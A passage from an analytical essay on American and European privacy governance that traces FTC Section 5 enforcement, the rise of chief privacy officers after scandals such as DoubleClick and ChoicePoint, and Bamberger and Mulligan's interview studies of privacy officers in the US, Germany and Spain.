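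Together, the rulings allow the FTC to enforce a vague duty but make a vague order harder to defend. Google's order used much the same wording as LabMD's, though a company that consents to an order gives up its right to court review. The FTC responded with more specific security orders. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said that new orders named particular safeguards, such as encryption and yearly staff training. They also required companies to present their security programs to their boards every year and have a senior officer certify compliance. A list of safeguards leaves privacy and security officers less to interpret, but presenting to the board every year gives them a better chance to be heard than many had before.

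### A smaller threat after AMG Capital

From the 1980s, courts let the FTC obtain money for consumers under the provision that allows it to seek injunctions. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender, that the provision did not allow this. The FTC can still seek money for a breach of Section 5 alone, but it generally has to win an administrative order first. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

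That test is poorly suited to novel privacy cases. The harder it was for a company to know it was doing wrong, the weaker the FTC's claim for money. Lilly would almost certainly have paid nothing under the test for its stray email, and Sears could have pointed to its user agreement in its defense.

The ruling affected privacy cases less than consumer fraud cases, since most companies in privacy cases had paid nothing anyway. But the FTC lost a threat it could use in negotiations, especially against companies that had charged customers for a deceptive service. It could still seek penalties for breaching an order or violating specific statutes, such as the one on children's privacy. The threat therefore stayed about the same for companies already under an order but shrank for those that weren't. If the size of the threat gives privacy officers their authority, officers at companies without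 an order should have lost some of it after 2021.

### Section 5 in 2025 and 2026

The wording of Section 5 has hardly changed since Google's settlement, but the people who apply it now describe it more narrowly. Christopher Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in September 2025 that no reinterpretation of old settlements would "transform Section 5 into an omnibus privacy law". According to AdExchanger's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief* (2025), he accused the previous leadership of pretending that the section gave the agency broad authority. He said the agency would bring cases only where economic analysis supported them, and stressed that people get free online services because companies collect their data. He shook his head when asked whether anything was worth saving from the previous leadership's first step towards rules on "surveillance advertising".

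Mufarrige also promised to investigate companies that bury important privacy information or mislead people about their choices. The Sears case rested on a similar theory. He singled out children's privacy, where a specific statute allows fines. That month, Disney agreed to pay $10 million over the collection of data from children who watched its videos on YouTube.

The FTC also kept using long consent orders. In January 2026 it finalized a 20-year order against General Motors, which the agency's previous leadership had negotiated a year earlier. The FTC had accused the carmaker of collecting and selling data on drivers' locations and driving habits without their informed consent. A privacy officer at another car company could reasonably cite that order to argue against a similar sale. Section 5 would be harder to use against a data practice that the company disclosed clearly and that caused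 no obvious financial harm.

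## Scandals, complaints and the first chief privacy officers

The FTC settled privacy cases with GeoCities in 1998 and Eli Lilly in 2002. By one count, more than 200 large American companies already had a CPO in 2001. They can't have hired CPOs mainly for their expertise in the FTC's privacy settlements, because few such settlements existed yet. Press reports, company filings and advocates' complaints from the time suggest other motives, some of which had little to do with the law.

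### Privacy officers before the DoubleClick scandal

Two people have a claim to be the first CPO. Ray Everett-Church, a lawyer who had helped found an anti-spam group, took the post at the internet company AllAdvantage in 1999, and a CircleID profile, *Ray Everett-Church*, credits him with creating the post. But Jennifer Barrett took on the role at Acxiom, a data broker, in 1991, according to IAPP's *10 in 2010 a chat with Jennifer Barrett* (2010). It took up about a quarter of her time. There was no general privacy law to interpret, and she worked mostly on the marketing industry's own guidelines for telephone calls and direct mail.

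AllAdvantage had no scandal of its own. As an investor explained in Mills's *AllAdvantage* (2000), it paid its members to let it watch their online transactions, and advertisers covered the cost. Few people would sign up for that with a company they distrusted, so AllAdvantage probably appointed a privacy officer partly to attract members. In June 2000, MVALUE.com, which paid its members cash for personal data, appointed one lawyer as both general counsel and chief privacy officer, according to its press release, *MVALUE.com Names General Counsel, Chief Privacy Officer* (2000).

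After state regulators sued US Bancorp for selling customers' financial data to telemarketers, the Minneapolis bank hired its first privacy officer in August 1999 to reassure customers, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Enforcement by state officials, not the FTC, had therefore helped to create at least one post before the DoubleClick scandal.

### DoubleClick and Abacus

DoubleClick placed advertisements on other companies' websites. When someone's browser first loaded one of its ads, DoubleClick stored a cookie, a small file containing a unique number, on that person's computer. It read the number whenever the browser visited another site that carried its ads, so it could track the browser across those sites without knowing whose it was. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Injunction, Request for Investigation and for Other Relief* quotes the company's 1997 privacy policy, which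 promised that users "remain completely anonymous".

In June 1999 DoubleClick agreed to buy Abacus Direct, which pooled customer records from more than a thousand catalogue companies and other direct marketers. Abacus had over 88 million profiles of named buyers. DoubleClick then revised its policy to say it would give people notice and a choice if it ever matched its own data with Abacus's. When the merger closed in November, DoubleClick revised the policy again and announced a database that would match the two.

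The matching depended on websites that had their customers' names. If a woman typed her name and address into an order form on a participating site, the site would pass them to Abacus, which would link them to the number in her DoubleClick cookie. DoubleClick could then attach her name to her visits to other sites, including sites where she had never identified herself. The company promised to leave out medical and financial details and to let people opt out. EPIC objected that the vast majority of users never visited DoubleClick's own website, and so never learned that they could opt out.

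By mid-February 2000, DoubleClick faced six privacy lawsuits. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, had started a campaign on February 1. CDT's *Additional Statement of Facts and Grounds for Relief* (2000) reported that within about three weeks more than 40,000 people had used the group's website to opt out and 25,000 had written to DoubleClick in protest.

EPIC filed its complaint with the FTC on February 10, but *DoubleClick Documents Reveal More Legal, Regulatory Troubles* (Parker, 2000) reported that the FTC's letter announcing an inquiry had reached DoubleClick on February 8. The complaint therefore cannot have started the inquiry, although advocates had been criticising the merger for months.

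DoubleClick disclosed the FTC's letter in documents for a sale of new shares. In its prospectus, DoubleClick (2000) warned that the lawsuits and inquiries might force it to delay products or change its plans. Investors still paid $90.25 a share, and the company raised about $500 million. The shares had peaked at $118.50 on February 10, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2000), and stood at about $83 on March 2. That fall cut the company's market value by roughly $4 billion while the Nasdaq was still rising. The sale of new shares may explain some of the fall, but the loss was far larger than any penalty the FTC could have imposed for a first violation.

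DoubleClick's business customers were also getting nervous. The search engine AltaVista, which had brought in about 11 percent of DoubleClick's 1999 revenue, decided to track only users who agreed to it. The delivery company Kozmo.com reportedly wanted to end its contract early. Parker's *DoubleClick Drops Controversial Plan* (2000) suggests that these defections may have finally persuaded the company to drop its plan.

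On March 2 DoubleClick's chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, said it had been a mistake to plan to merge names with browsing data "in the absence of government and industry privacy standards". He promised not to link the two until government and industry had agreed on standards. At least by O'Connor's account, uncertainty about the rules was a reason not to combine the data.

DoubleClick had no CPO when it made that decision. Six days later it announced that it had hired Jules Polonetsky, New York City's consumer affairs commissioner. According to Parker's *DoubleClick Brings Big Names Aboard to Address Privacy Concerns* (2000), Polonetsky would report directly to the board, act as a sort of ombudsman for internet users, and help DoubleClick's clients write and enforce their own privacy policies.

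In Carson's *DoubleClick*, a retrospective for the IAPP, Polonetsky recalled that he "certainly didn't know a great deal about privacy or data protection", so he was not an obvious choice for a company that wanted a forecast of privacy law. But he knew how a consumer protection agency worked, and the public had reason to see him as being on its side. His hiring fits resource dependence theory, in which power goes to people who can secure outsiders' approval, better than it fits the idea that companies were hiring people to interpret vague law.

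Polonetsky also said the crisis helped him win approval for policies and staff that would have taken much more persuasion in quieter times. His team soon included a lawyer, a compliance officer and a technologist, and they had only a few months to prepare for an outside audit.

The FTC closed its investigation in January 2001. E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Ends DoubleClick Privacy Probe* quotes the agency's letter, which said it appeared that DoubleClick had never used personal information in ways its privacy policy didn't disclose, and had never combined the Abacus data with browsing records from its clients' sites. The FTC added that closing the case was not necessarily a finding of innocence. DoubleClick had given up a plan central to a $1.7 billion acquisition without any finding that it had broken the law.

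### How advocates used the FTC

EPIC asked the FTC to make DoubleClick destroy the records it had collected while promising anonymity, get users' express consent, and pay half the revenue it had earned from the practices. The agency ordered none of this. A complaint was still useful to advocates because it cost little and, unlike a lawsuit, didn't require a client who could prove damages. EPIC attached copies of DoubleClick's old privacy policies, so any journalist could compare what the company had promised with what it now planned to do.

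CDT filed a further statement on February 29 with the ACLU and three other groups. They relied more on unfairness than on broken promises, and closely followed the legal test for unfairness. DoubleClick had refused to name the participating websites, and CDT argued that consumers therefore could not reasonably avoid the injury. CDT had earlier asked the FTC to act on Intel's plan to put serial numbers in its processors.

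Advocates also pressured companies directly. CDT told an online delivery service that DoubleClick was receiving the titles of videos its customers searched for, and the service stopped using DoubleClick for its ads. The FTC's public workshops gave advocates another way to apply pressure. In November 1999, the FTC and the Commerce Department held one on online profiling, where companies had to discuss the practice in front of regulators and critics.

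All this made a vague law riskier for companies than the FTC's small staff could have made it alone. A privacy officer could warn executives that an advocacy group might file a complaint within weeks of a launch, and point to DoubleClick as an example of what could follow.

### IBM and the early counts

IBM appointed Harriet Pearson as its CPO in late 2000. She had been developing the company's privacy policy since 1996, according to Bryant's *A conversation with privacy pioneer Harriet Pearson*. IBM had suffered no scandal like DoubleClick's, but Pearson had joined DoubleClick's new privacy advisory board that May and could learn from its troubles. Explaining her appointment, IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, said that customers' worries about the misuse of their information had to be addressed if online business was "to reach its full potential", according to Computerworld.

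Several other appointments also gave a new title to existing work. *Oh No, Not Another O!*, a sceptical CIO magazine article from about the same time, notes that most businesses already had somebody handling privacy, usually a company lawyer. Verizon's CPO had been doing the job since 1994. A sudden rise in the number of CPOs could therefore exaggerate how much companies had changed.

Early counts of CPOs were guesses. Computerworld estimated that there might be fewer than 75 when IBM named Pearson, while CIO's sources put the number at no more than 100. One meeting of the new Association of Corporate Privacy Officers drew 67 people. Bankers' Hotline's *CPO* (2001) counted over 200 and reported a forecast that most medium-sized and large companies would have one by 2005. Alan Westin, a prominent privacy scholar who published a privacy magazine for businesses, expected the number to grow exponentially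 as more companies faced lawsuits.

According to Heffes's *Privacy issues*, growth in the number of chief privacy officers (CPOs) came to a "screeching halt" when companies cut their budgets after the recession and the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2005, only 74 Fortune 500 companies mentioned a CPO on their websites or in their other literature.

Reporting lines varied too. Everett-Church reported to AllAdvantage's chief executive, but the other CPOs that CIO interviewed reported to a general counsel, a chief operating officer or a vice president of compliance. Disney's CPO reported to its general counsel and Microsoft's to its chief operating officer.

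Advocates doubted that the CPO posts meant much. Andrew Shen of EPIC told CIO that some CPOs were "PR gloss", and the analyst James Grady asked whether anything had changed at companies that had appointed one. Jason Catlett, who ran the advocacy group Junkbusters, made a similar objection to DoubleClick's advisory board. He said in Parker's *DoubleClick Puts Together Privacy Advisory Board* (2000) that nobody should expect people who served at the pleasure of DoubleClick's board to make the company protect privacy. The objection could also apply to a CPO, whom the company could dismiss. Some officers replied with examples of deals they had stopped, though these examples are self-reported.

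### ChoicePoint and the duty to disclose breaches

DoubleClick had announced its plans in a public privacy policy. Outsiders were much less likely to learn that criminals had gained access to a company's files, since the company could usually keep quiet. A California law that took effect in July 2003 changed this by requiring companies to notify state residents when an unauthorised person obtained certain unencrypted personal data, such as Social Security numbers.

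Both before and after the law, criminals posed as legitimate businesses to open accounts with ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, and buy people's personal information. Federal officials arrested two people over the earlier fraud in 2002. That fraud exposed at least 7,000 people and caused at least $1 million in losses, but received no public attention at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChoicePoint Had Earlier Data Leak*. A prosecutor told AccessWDUN that he didn't believe ChoicePoint had notified the victims.

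ChoicePoint discovered the later fraud in 2004. It said investigators had asked it not to tell consumers until January 2005. It then wrote to about 35,000 Californians, and the letters soon made national news. Within weeks it began writing to another 110,000 people in other states, where no law required it to.

ChoicePoint said it had widened the warnings after learning from investigators that the fraud was national. The ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* points out that the company did so only after the California letters became public. The ACLU also found in a securities filing that ChoicePoint had counted only records accessed after July 1, 2003, the day the law took effect, so the number of victims may have been higher.

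ChoicePoint then created an office of credentialing, compliance and privacy. Curling (2005) testified to the Senate for the company that the office would ultimately report to a privacy committee of the board. Carol DiBattiste, a former federal prosecutor, left the Transportation Security Administration to run it. PrivacyClue's blog post *Privacy breaches pay off* (2005) cited a newspaper report that she would earn $500,000 a year, plus almost as much in guaranteed first-year bonuses.

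The chairman of the board's privacy committee wanted "a strong voice outside the day-to-day business", according to SC Media's *Choicepoint appoints privacy head to “regain trust”*. IAPP's *ChoicePoint names Carol DiBattiste General Counsel and CPO* (2006) reports that DiBattiste was also the company's general counsel by November 2006. The second role probably gave her more influence but made it harder for her to stand apart from the business, because a general counsel's job is to defend the company.

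The two frauds are the closest thing to an experiment in this history, because they involved the same company and much the same trick. They differed in size, and a theft of 145,000 records might have become public even without the law. But the first letters went only to Californians, which is hard to explain unless the law prompted them.

California's law also complicates the argument for vagueness. It left privacy officers fairly little to interpret about when to notify people, and it set no general standard for protecting data. But it made regulators, customers and journalists more likely to hear about a failure. The FTC and 44 states later reached settlements with ChoicePoint, and dozens of states passed similar notification laws. The clear disclosure rule had made vaguer security duties easier to enforce and had given privacy officers a more frightening example to cite.

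### What the order of events can show

DoubleClick's scandal came too late to have caused the appointments at Acxiom, AllAdvantage or US Bancorp, and Polonetsky arrived too late to have caused DoubleClick's retreat. *Internet Advertising Bureau Forms Privacy Council*, an InternetNews article, says that companies created CPO posts mostly in reaction to DoubleClick. That is plausible for the appointments that followed the scandal, but several other pressures arose at almost the same time.

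The threat of a new law was one reason to appoint a CPO. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for privacy legislation after its survey found that only 20 percent of websites offered what it considered basic protection. A company that appointed a CPO could cite this as evidence that the industry could regulate itself. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for such a law. Growth in CPO posts stalled at about that time, but the economy also stalled, which may explain the slowdown.

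Congress had also passed a financial privacy statute in 1999, and federal health privacy rules followed in December 2000. The health rules required hospitals, insurers and others they covered to designate a privacy official, so in health care a detailed law created the posts directly. Westin told Heffes that regulation in these industries was one of the main reasons businesses paid attention to privacy. Pearson also recalled that companies' biggest early concern was complying with health privacy and other rules, according to *Chief Privacy Officer Profession Grows with Big Data Field*.

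Multinational companies also had to consider European law. The EU's 1995 directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, American companies could receive such data if they publicly promised to follow privacy principles, which the FTC could enforce. IBM wanted Pearson to unify its privacy work worldwide, which would have helped it deal with European law, though Gerstner's statement stressed customers.

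Companies most readily cited fear of losing customers as their motive. When Microsoft (1999) announced new privacy measures, its chief operating officer called inadequate privacy protection "a top barrier to the continued growth of e-commerce". Executives had reason to prefer this explanation, since it sounds better than fear of being sued. But it also fits AllAdvantage, which had a privacy officer before any known trouble with regulators.

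Differences between industries are more informative than dates, because all companies experienced the same events. Among the Fortune 500 in 2005, 13 of the 25 computer companies had a CPO, compared with 14 of the 69 banks and other financial companies. Banks were under detailed privacy rules, while computer companies were regulated mainly under Section 5, so the difference is what Bamberger and Mulligan's argument would predict. However, banks already had large compliance departments, which may have been doing the same work without a CPO.

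## Interviews with American chief privacy officers

To judge how much CPOs changed companies, we need to know how companies handled privacy before, which few researchers had studied. Greenaway and Chan (2005), in *Theoretical Explanations for Firms' Information Privacy Behaviors*, reviewed information systems research and found that most of it concerned consumers' attitudes or website privacy policies. When Bamberger and Mulligan started their study, they knew of only one sustained attempt to see how companies managed privacy in practice, H. Jeff Smith's study of seven American companies.

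### Smith's seven companies

In *Managing Privacy*, Smith (1994) examined companies such as insurers, banks and credit card firms. Many had no comprehensive policy on who could see or share personal data, and companies often did not follow the policies they had. Few wanted to lead on privacy, and they tended to write guidelines only after pressure from consumers, the media or legislators.

Bamberger and Mulligan gave Solove a similar account of the period. Low-level managers with no influence handled privacy, and when outsiders forced a company to respond, the mid-level managers who stepped in knew little about the subject.

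Ten years after his book, Smith was no more hopeful. He told a 2004 conference panel, whose remarks were published in *Information Privacy* (Chan, Culnan and colleagues, 2005), that companies "drift" until executives perceive an outside threat, and then react to it. He thought this was fairly rational. Very few companies that handled personal data had suffered a scandal bad enough to hurt their profits, so an executive could reasonably decide to take the risk. A company that restricted its own use of data before its competitors did might also end up at a disadvantage. Smith therefore expected little from managers unless the law or the market pushed them.

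Mary Culnan, another member of the panel, described a case in which market pressure did protect privacy. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax planned to sell small businesses a CD-ROM of consumers' names and addresses, taken from credit reports. Lotus's chief executive received some 70,000 emails, many of them abusive. The product never went on sale, even though no court or regulator intervened.

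Culnan also described a more recent failure, in 2003, when the airline JetBlue violated its own privacy policy by giving passenger data to a government contractor that wanted to test data-mining software. JetBlue's chief executive said he had no idea that the data had left the company. The drift that Smith described had not ended everywhere, even though large companies had been appointing CPOs for several years.

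### Nine leading officers

Bamberger and Mulligan began their interviews in 2008. They asked privacy specialists in universities, law firms, companies, trade groups, advocacy groups, government and the press to name the leaders of the field. This produced a snowball sample, in which contacts suggest further contacts. According to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*, the American study covered the CPOs of nine companies.

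Bamberger and Mulligan (2011) interviewed chief privacy officers for *New Governance, Chief Privacy Officers, and the Corporate Management of Information Privacy*. Each officer's first interview lasted between an hour and a half and two and a quarter hours, and was nearly always in person. The officers also filled in questionnaires about their careers and companies, and answered later questions by phone and email. Bamberger and Mulligan also read internal organisation charts, descriptions of procedures and training materials, and talked to managers and engineers who had to carry out the policies.

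Most of the officers worked at large corporations but otherwise had little in common. Some were lawyers, while others came from operations or technology. Some worked in the legal department, and others had offices of their own. Some of their companies were in industries with their own privacy statutes, and others were not.

### What the officers said about their work

Bamberger and Mulligan found that the officers described privacy in strikingly similar ways. The officers obeyed the statutes but treated them as a minimum. One said that the law "will only get you so far", and another pointed out that in many areas there was no law at all.

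The gaps were widest for new technology. Bamberger and Mulligan give the example of a world of small networked devices that constantly pass data to each other. A company may have told its customers about these transfers and broken no statute, yet the fact that a transfer occurred can reveal where someone is or what medical treatment they need. For instance, if Brightsleep's app contacted a server from a hospital at three in the morning, the connection alone would suggest that the user was a patient there.

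The officers decided what to do beyond the statutes by asking what customers expected. All of them included customers' expectations in the company's idea of privacy, and they used words such as "trust", "integrity" and "responsibility". Their companies wrote internal rules, a kind of "company law", that applied in every country where they did business. Because expectations changed with technology, the officers tried to work out in advance which products might upset people.

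However, managing privacy as a risk to customers' trust has a weakness, because customers can be upset only by what they find out about. If they can't see how a company uses their data and probably never will, an officer who argues from trust has a weaker case than one who can say that customers have a right to refuse.

The officers' bosses usually had no clear idea what a privacy program should contain. One CPO recalled being asked for a "wonderful" program and then hearing, "you tell us what that means". The officers belonged to senior management, often to the small group of top executives, and could put privacy policies to the board. Unlike the managers in Smith's day, they also took part in strategic decisions.

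The chief privacy officers spent about half their time with people outside their companies, including officials, advocates and other privacy officers. They considered this necessary to keep company policy in line with changing expectations. It left only half their time for work inside a very large company, so they needed other people to do much of the daily work.

### Staff inside the business units

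All the officers wanted the units that designed and sold products to include trained employees who could raise privacy problems while a project was still being developed. One company had 20 people who worked only on privacy and directed another 300 to implement it in their own business units. A second had 30 to 40 full-time privacy employees and 400 part-time ones. A third had about 18 full-time privacy managers, not counting lawyers.

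The most junior of these employees mainly spotted problems and passed them on. More senior ones wrote policies for their unit together with the CPO's office. Some companies also gave managers tools to use on their own, such as a questionnaire that adapted its questions to the project and kept a record for auditors. Others used forms only to flag problems for an expert. In some companies the embedded staff reported to the CPO, and in others to a business executive, who might have more interest in launching the product.

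The chief privacy officers wanted executives to be responsible for privacy in their own units. One said the privacy team was "not responsible for compliance" and only enabled the business to comply. This officer would have a unit audited after hearing bad reports about it. Companies could also record privacy problems in the same systems that tracked cost and performance, where managers who never read a privacy policy would see them.

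Most privacy offices were much smaller. *Benchmarking Privacy*, a survey from about the time of the interviews, found that 22 percent of privacy leaders had no full-time staff. But 55 percent of organisations used privacy liaisons, employees outside the privacy office who had some privacy duties. Embedding staff had therefore spread well beyond the leading companies, though it was probably rare to have hundreds of liaisons. The number of liaisons also does not show how many hours a week they spent on privacy.

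### From unclear duties to authority

The officers attributed their standing to the ambiguity of American privacy law, and Bamberger and Mulligan based their causal argument on that explanation. Executives cannot tell what the statutes require of a new product, so they rely on the CPO's expertise. Since they don't know what a good privacy program would look like, they also leave the CPO free to design it. This discretion and the company's dependence on the CPO's judgement give the CPO authority over other managers.

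The FTC made the law's uncertainty hard to ignore. After cases such as Sears, a company could no longer protect itself just by perfecting its disclaimers. One officer described the agency as an "extra layer" that required companies to ask what they should do beyond strict compliance. Breach-notification laws added pressure by making failures public.

The weakest step is inferring authority from discretion. Suppose Brightsleep's chief executive tells its new privacy officer to build a wonderful program. The officer writes the policies, trains the staff and designs the questionnaires without interference. Then the sales team proposes selling users' locations, and the chief executive approves the sale over the officer's objection. The officer had complete discretion over the program but no authority over the product. Access to the board and the ability to call for an audit are better signs of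 authority, but Bamberger and Mulligan's summary of the American interviews gives no example of an officer stopping a sale or launch.

It is also unclear how much of the uncertainty came from the law. One officer said that "the rules change" because customers' expectations change, and those expectations would change under almost any statute. Executives may also have deferred to CPOs because the job was new. A company's first head of cybersecurity might have had the same freedom even under very precise rules.

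To support their reading, Bamberger and Mulligan cite organisational research on professionals who interpret an uncertain environment for a company, as well as Pfeffer and Salancik's resource dependence theory. Under that theory, an officer whom the FTC trusted could stay powerful even if the law became clear. The officers both interpreted the law and dealt with the FTC, so their interviews can't show which role gave them power.

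Some of the nine companies were under detailed statutes and others were not. If the ambiguity argument is right, officers at the companies with detailed statutes should have had less authority. Bamberger and Mulligan do not report such a difference, and they stress how similar the accounts were. That similarity is mild evidence against the argument, though they could answer that even a bank or a hospital has to decide many things its statute doesn't cover, and that nine companies are too few for the comparison. In 2005, a larger share of computer companies than banks had CPOs, which supports the argument, but only on whether the post existed.

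### One foot outside the company

Bamberger and Mulligan call the officers "boundary-spanning" because they brought outside demands into the company's decisions. The two told Solove that having one foot outside the company made a CPO more independent and more important. The officer could tell executives what advocates or regulators were likely to object to next, which one interviewee called "thinking around corners".

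Bamberger and Mulligan open their book with Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison as a result. Several years later, in a secret court, it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customers' information. The statutes had not changed in the meantime, they note, but Yahoo had given its privacy and law enforcement staff more power and resources and started a human rights program.

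The staff may well have made a difference, but the scandal may have too. Yahoo's leaders had faced lawsuits and a congressional hearing over Shi Tao, and that experience could have led the company to resist the next government without much prompting from its privacy officer. The two demands also came from different governments, and a company can challenge the American government in an American court. The case fits Smith's account about as well as Bamberger and Mulligan's, since Yahoo changed after an outside threat.

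Officers who keep some independence from their organization can also lose the trust of colleagues. Mulligan and Bamberger heard this from privacy officers in American federal agencies, who needed to be involved from the start of a project to assess it properly. "You can't get in the tent if you are totally independent," one of them said. An officer who has just fought a program's leaders over strategy may not be invited into the next project. Mulligan and Bamberger's solution is for the CPO to argue with top management while trained employees whom the business units regard as their own people handle the daily decisions. This seems sensible, though those employees may find it hard to tell their own team to stop.

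### Help from rival companies

An officer who has to say what a vague duty requires needs evidence, which can be expensive. One CPO said there was no chance of getting $500,000 for research on opt-in consent, because hardly anyone outside the profession understood the subject. Instead, the CPO learned from officers at companies with strong programs, such as Microsoft and Procter & Gamble. The IAPP published advice on good practice and held events where officers could meet.

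One officer said that protecting personal information was worth more to an industry than to any single company. A scandal at one online store can make customers wary of all online stores, or persuade legislators to regulate them all, so each store has a reason to help its competitors avoid scandals.

Sharing also weakened one of Smith's reasons for expecting companies to drift. If an executive is afraid to move first, the privacy officer can point out that three competitors already use the safeguard. But the executive can use the same information to ask why the company should do more than its competitors. Greenaway and Chan had argued that most companies' privacy behaviour responds to outside pressure, and that some companies imitate their peers. Professional networks probably did more to bring weak programs up to a common level than to encourage anyone to go beyond it.

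The network also affects how strong the interviews are as evidence. The officers went to the same events and exchanged advice, and Bamberger and Mulligan chose a method that tends to find people with many connections. Nine officers who agree that privacy "equates to trust" may have reached that view separately at nine companies or heard it from each other.

### What nine leaders can show

Bamberger and Mulligan used Smith's study to measure how much companies had improved on privacy. But Smith studied financial companies, according to Greenaway and Chan, while Bamberger and Mulligan studied companies that came from several industries and had a reputation for privacy. Some of the difference between 1994 and 2008 could therefore come from studying different kinds of companies. Privacy staff, training and professional associations grew over those years, so it is hard to believe that nothing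 changed, but the interviews can't show how much an ordinary company changed.

Interviews with only successful officers are weak evidence of why they succeeded. Section 5 applied to most American companies, presumably including many whose privacy leader had no staff. If vague law produced strong officers by itself, there should have been far more of them. To find out what else was necessary, a researcher would have to interview weak officers as well and see how their companies differed. Company size, a recent scandal, a sympathetic chief executive or an unusually persuasive officer may have mattered.

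The officers were also describing their own importance, and as recognised leaders in their field they had reputations to maintain. The documents and the conversations with other employees provide some check on their accounts. An organisation chart can confirm that a company has 20 privacy staff, and an engineer can confirm that the questionnaire exists. It is much harder to confirm from these sources that executives deferred to the CPO when money was at stake.

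The study also did not measure what happened to products. Bamberger and Mulligan did not compare the data these companies collected with what similar companies collected, or count the designs that changed after a privacy review. Waldman later interviewed engineers and lawyers in the technology industry for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and heard much less encouraging accounts.

Bamberger and Mulligan anticipated the complaint about their sample. They wanted to find the companies that others looked to for good practice, and they say they did not intend the answers to apply to companies in general. They also expected leading companies to notice changes in regulation and public opinion early, and so to show where the field was going. This is a convincing defence of the description.

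It is a weaker defence of the advice Bamberger and Mulligan drew from the study. In their first article on the interviews, they warned legislators against reforms that would reduce regulators' flexibility, because these could destroy the protections developing inside companies. But a statute applies to ordinary companies as well as leading ones. If most companies had weak privacy offices, customers might have gained more from clear rules than they lost through any harm to the best offices.

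The post has also changed since the interviews. Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Leaders Confront Identity Crisis as AI Takes Hold* (2025) reports that new top-level jobs devoted only to privacy are becoming rarer, that pay has stagnated, and that the traditional CPO role has disappeared at some large companies, including Google. It attributes the earlier demand for CPOs to new privacy statutes in the United States and abroad, and the later decline to companies' growing experience with compliance. Crozier would have expected experts to lose power as their work became routine. But the demand for CPOs seems to have depended more on legislation than the nine officers' accounts suggest.

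Many of the remaining officers have taken on AI oversight, a newer and less settled subject. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) cites a 2024 IAPP survey in which 69 percent of CPOs reported such duties.

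## Interviews compared across five countries

The nine American companies were all subject to Section 5, so interviews with their officers could not show what effect a different kind of law would have had. Between 2010 and 2012, Bamberger and Mulligan asked privacy officers in Europe similar questions. One EU directive applied throughout, but each country had its own statute and regulator. They again sought out officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, mostly at large companies, so they were comparing each country's most respected privacy offices. The groups were small, with seven officers in Spain, for instance, judging by their job titles.

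### Germany

German law required a company to appoint a data protection officer (DPO) if more than nine of its employees processed personal data by automated means. The officer reported directly to top management and had a right to staff, money and training. The company could not lawfully punish the officer for professional judgements. A company that appointed nobody, or somebody unqualified, risked a fine of up to €50,000.

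Many companies ignored this duty or met it as cheaply as they could. One DPO guessed that more than half had no in-house officer, and that getting caught would cost about €10,000, "and who cares?" Companies could also hire an outside DPO, whose contract was easier to end than a protected employee's. A privacy officer at one multinational learned only after trying to reach the previous German DPO that the company had outsourced the job, and still didn't know the new DPO's name.

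The leading DPOs had far more influence. All of them dealt regularly with the board, and one personally trained about 70 business leaders and board members for an hour each. They had between 4 and 17 direct reports, and some companies had up to 300 more people with privacy duties in other departments. One DPO learned early on why these people mattered, after writing fifteen guidelines and policies in a day alone at headquarters. The documents had "absolutely no effect" because nobody in the business units put them into practice.

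The best German evidence of authority comes from a company where the privacy office made its approval a condition of the existing process for funding new software. The office could therefore stop a project before anyone had written the code. Bamberger and Mulligan's summary of the American interviews describes no comparable veto. But another German DPO described the job as giving advice, which the business was "relatively free" to reject.

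German regulators gave advice too. One company asked them to approve its binding corporate rules, the internal code under which a multinational moves personal data between countries. They told the company what they thought of the rules but refused formal approval because the law didn't provide for it. Some DPOs were in touch with regulators two or three times a year, and one was in touch about every six weeks. One officer took stubborn managers to meetings with the regulator so that they would hear the officer's warning from the regulator too.

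The DPOs sometimes preferred to consult each other first. One feared that regulators would "simply ask too much", and thought it safer to agree on an approach with other companies. If something went wrong, each could say that the others did the same. Thirteen privacy officers, most of them from very large German companies, met about every six months to exchange solutions. Companies were thus helping to set the standard that regulators would later apply to them, and they had an interest in not setting it too high.

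DPOs also had allies inside the company. Works councils represent a company's employees, and German law gives them a say in how the company monitors staff and uses their data. A French privacy officer explained that German councils could block a new computer system, while French ones only had a right to be informed. Employ

representatives also hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of Germany's largest companies. A DPO who objected to a system for tracking employees could therefore expect support from people management could not ignore.

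Bamberger and Mulligan compare works councils to American advocacy groups because both press companies from an independent position. However, a works council's legal power covers employees' data, so it has less reason to fight over how the company uses customers' data. Most German DPOs also had little or no contact with consumer or privacy groups. The councils may therefore have strengthened the DPO's position in general while protecting employees more than customers.

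Several officers also linked data protection to human dignity and to the use of personal records in Nazi persecution. At one company, the board discussed whether its binding corporate rules should cover only European data, as the law required, or everyone's. Some members objected that going further than the law could harm the business. The chief executive asked how the company could explain to a customer or employee in Nigeria that it took their data less seriously than an Austrian's, an argument that could have been made under almost any statute.

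The duty to appoint a DPO was decades old, but officers told Mulligan and Bamberger that the role had reached its full strength only in recent years. They credited higher fines, new laws on disclosing data breaches and bad publicity, which gave works councils and DPOs stronger arguments. Officers whose companies had suffered a scandal reported particular gains in power and resources. The statute's broad duties predated this change, so they cannot explain its timing. They may still have helped by giving DPOs something to interpret once executives had a reason to listen.

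### Spain

Strong enforcement was not enough to empower privacy officers in Spain. The country had one of the strictest privacy laws in Europe and a regulator that could impose large fines and publicise them. The regulator's staff, caseload and penalties had all grown. Yet most Spanish privacy officers were lawyers who worked on privacy only part of the time, rarely spoke to the board and told the business units what the law allowed.

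The rules were so detailed that several officers considered full compliance impossible. One called a provision on software security "diabolic" and challenged people in training sessions to name one Spanish company that obeyed it. Another used a "thermometer" to track how fully the company's processes complied with the articles of the law. It showed 82 percent, and the company accepted the risk of not complying with the rest. Companies with millions of customers expected some complaints to end in fines and budgeted for those fines like a tax.

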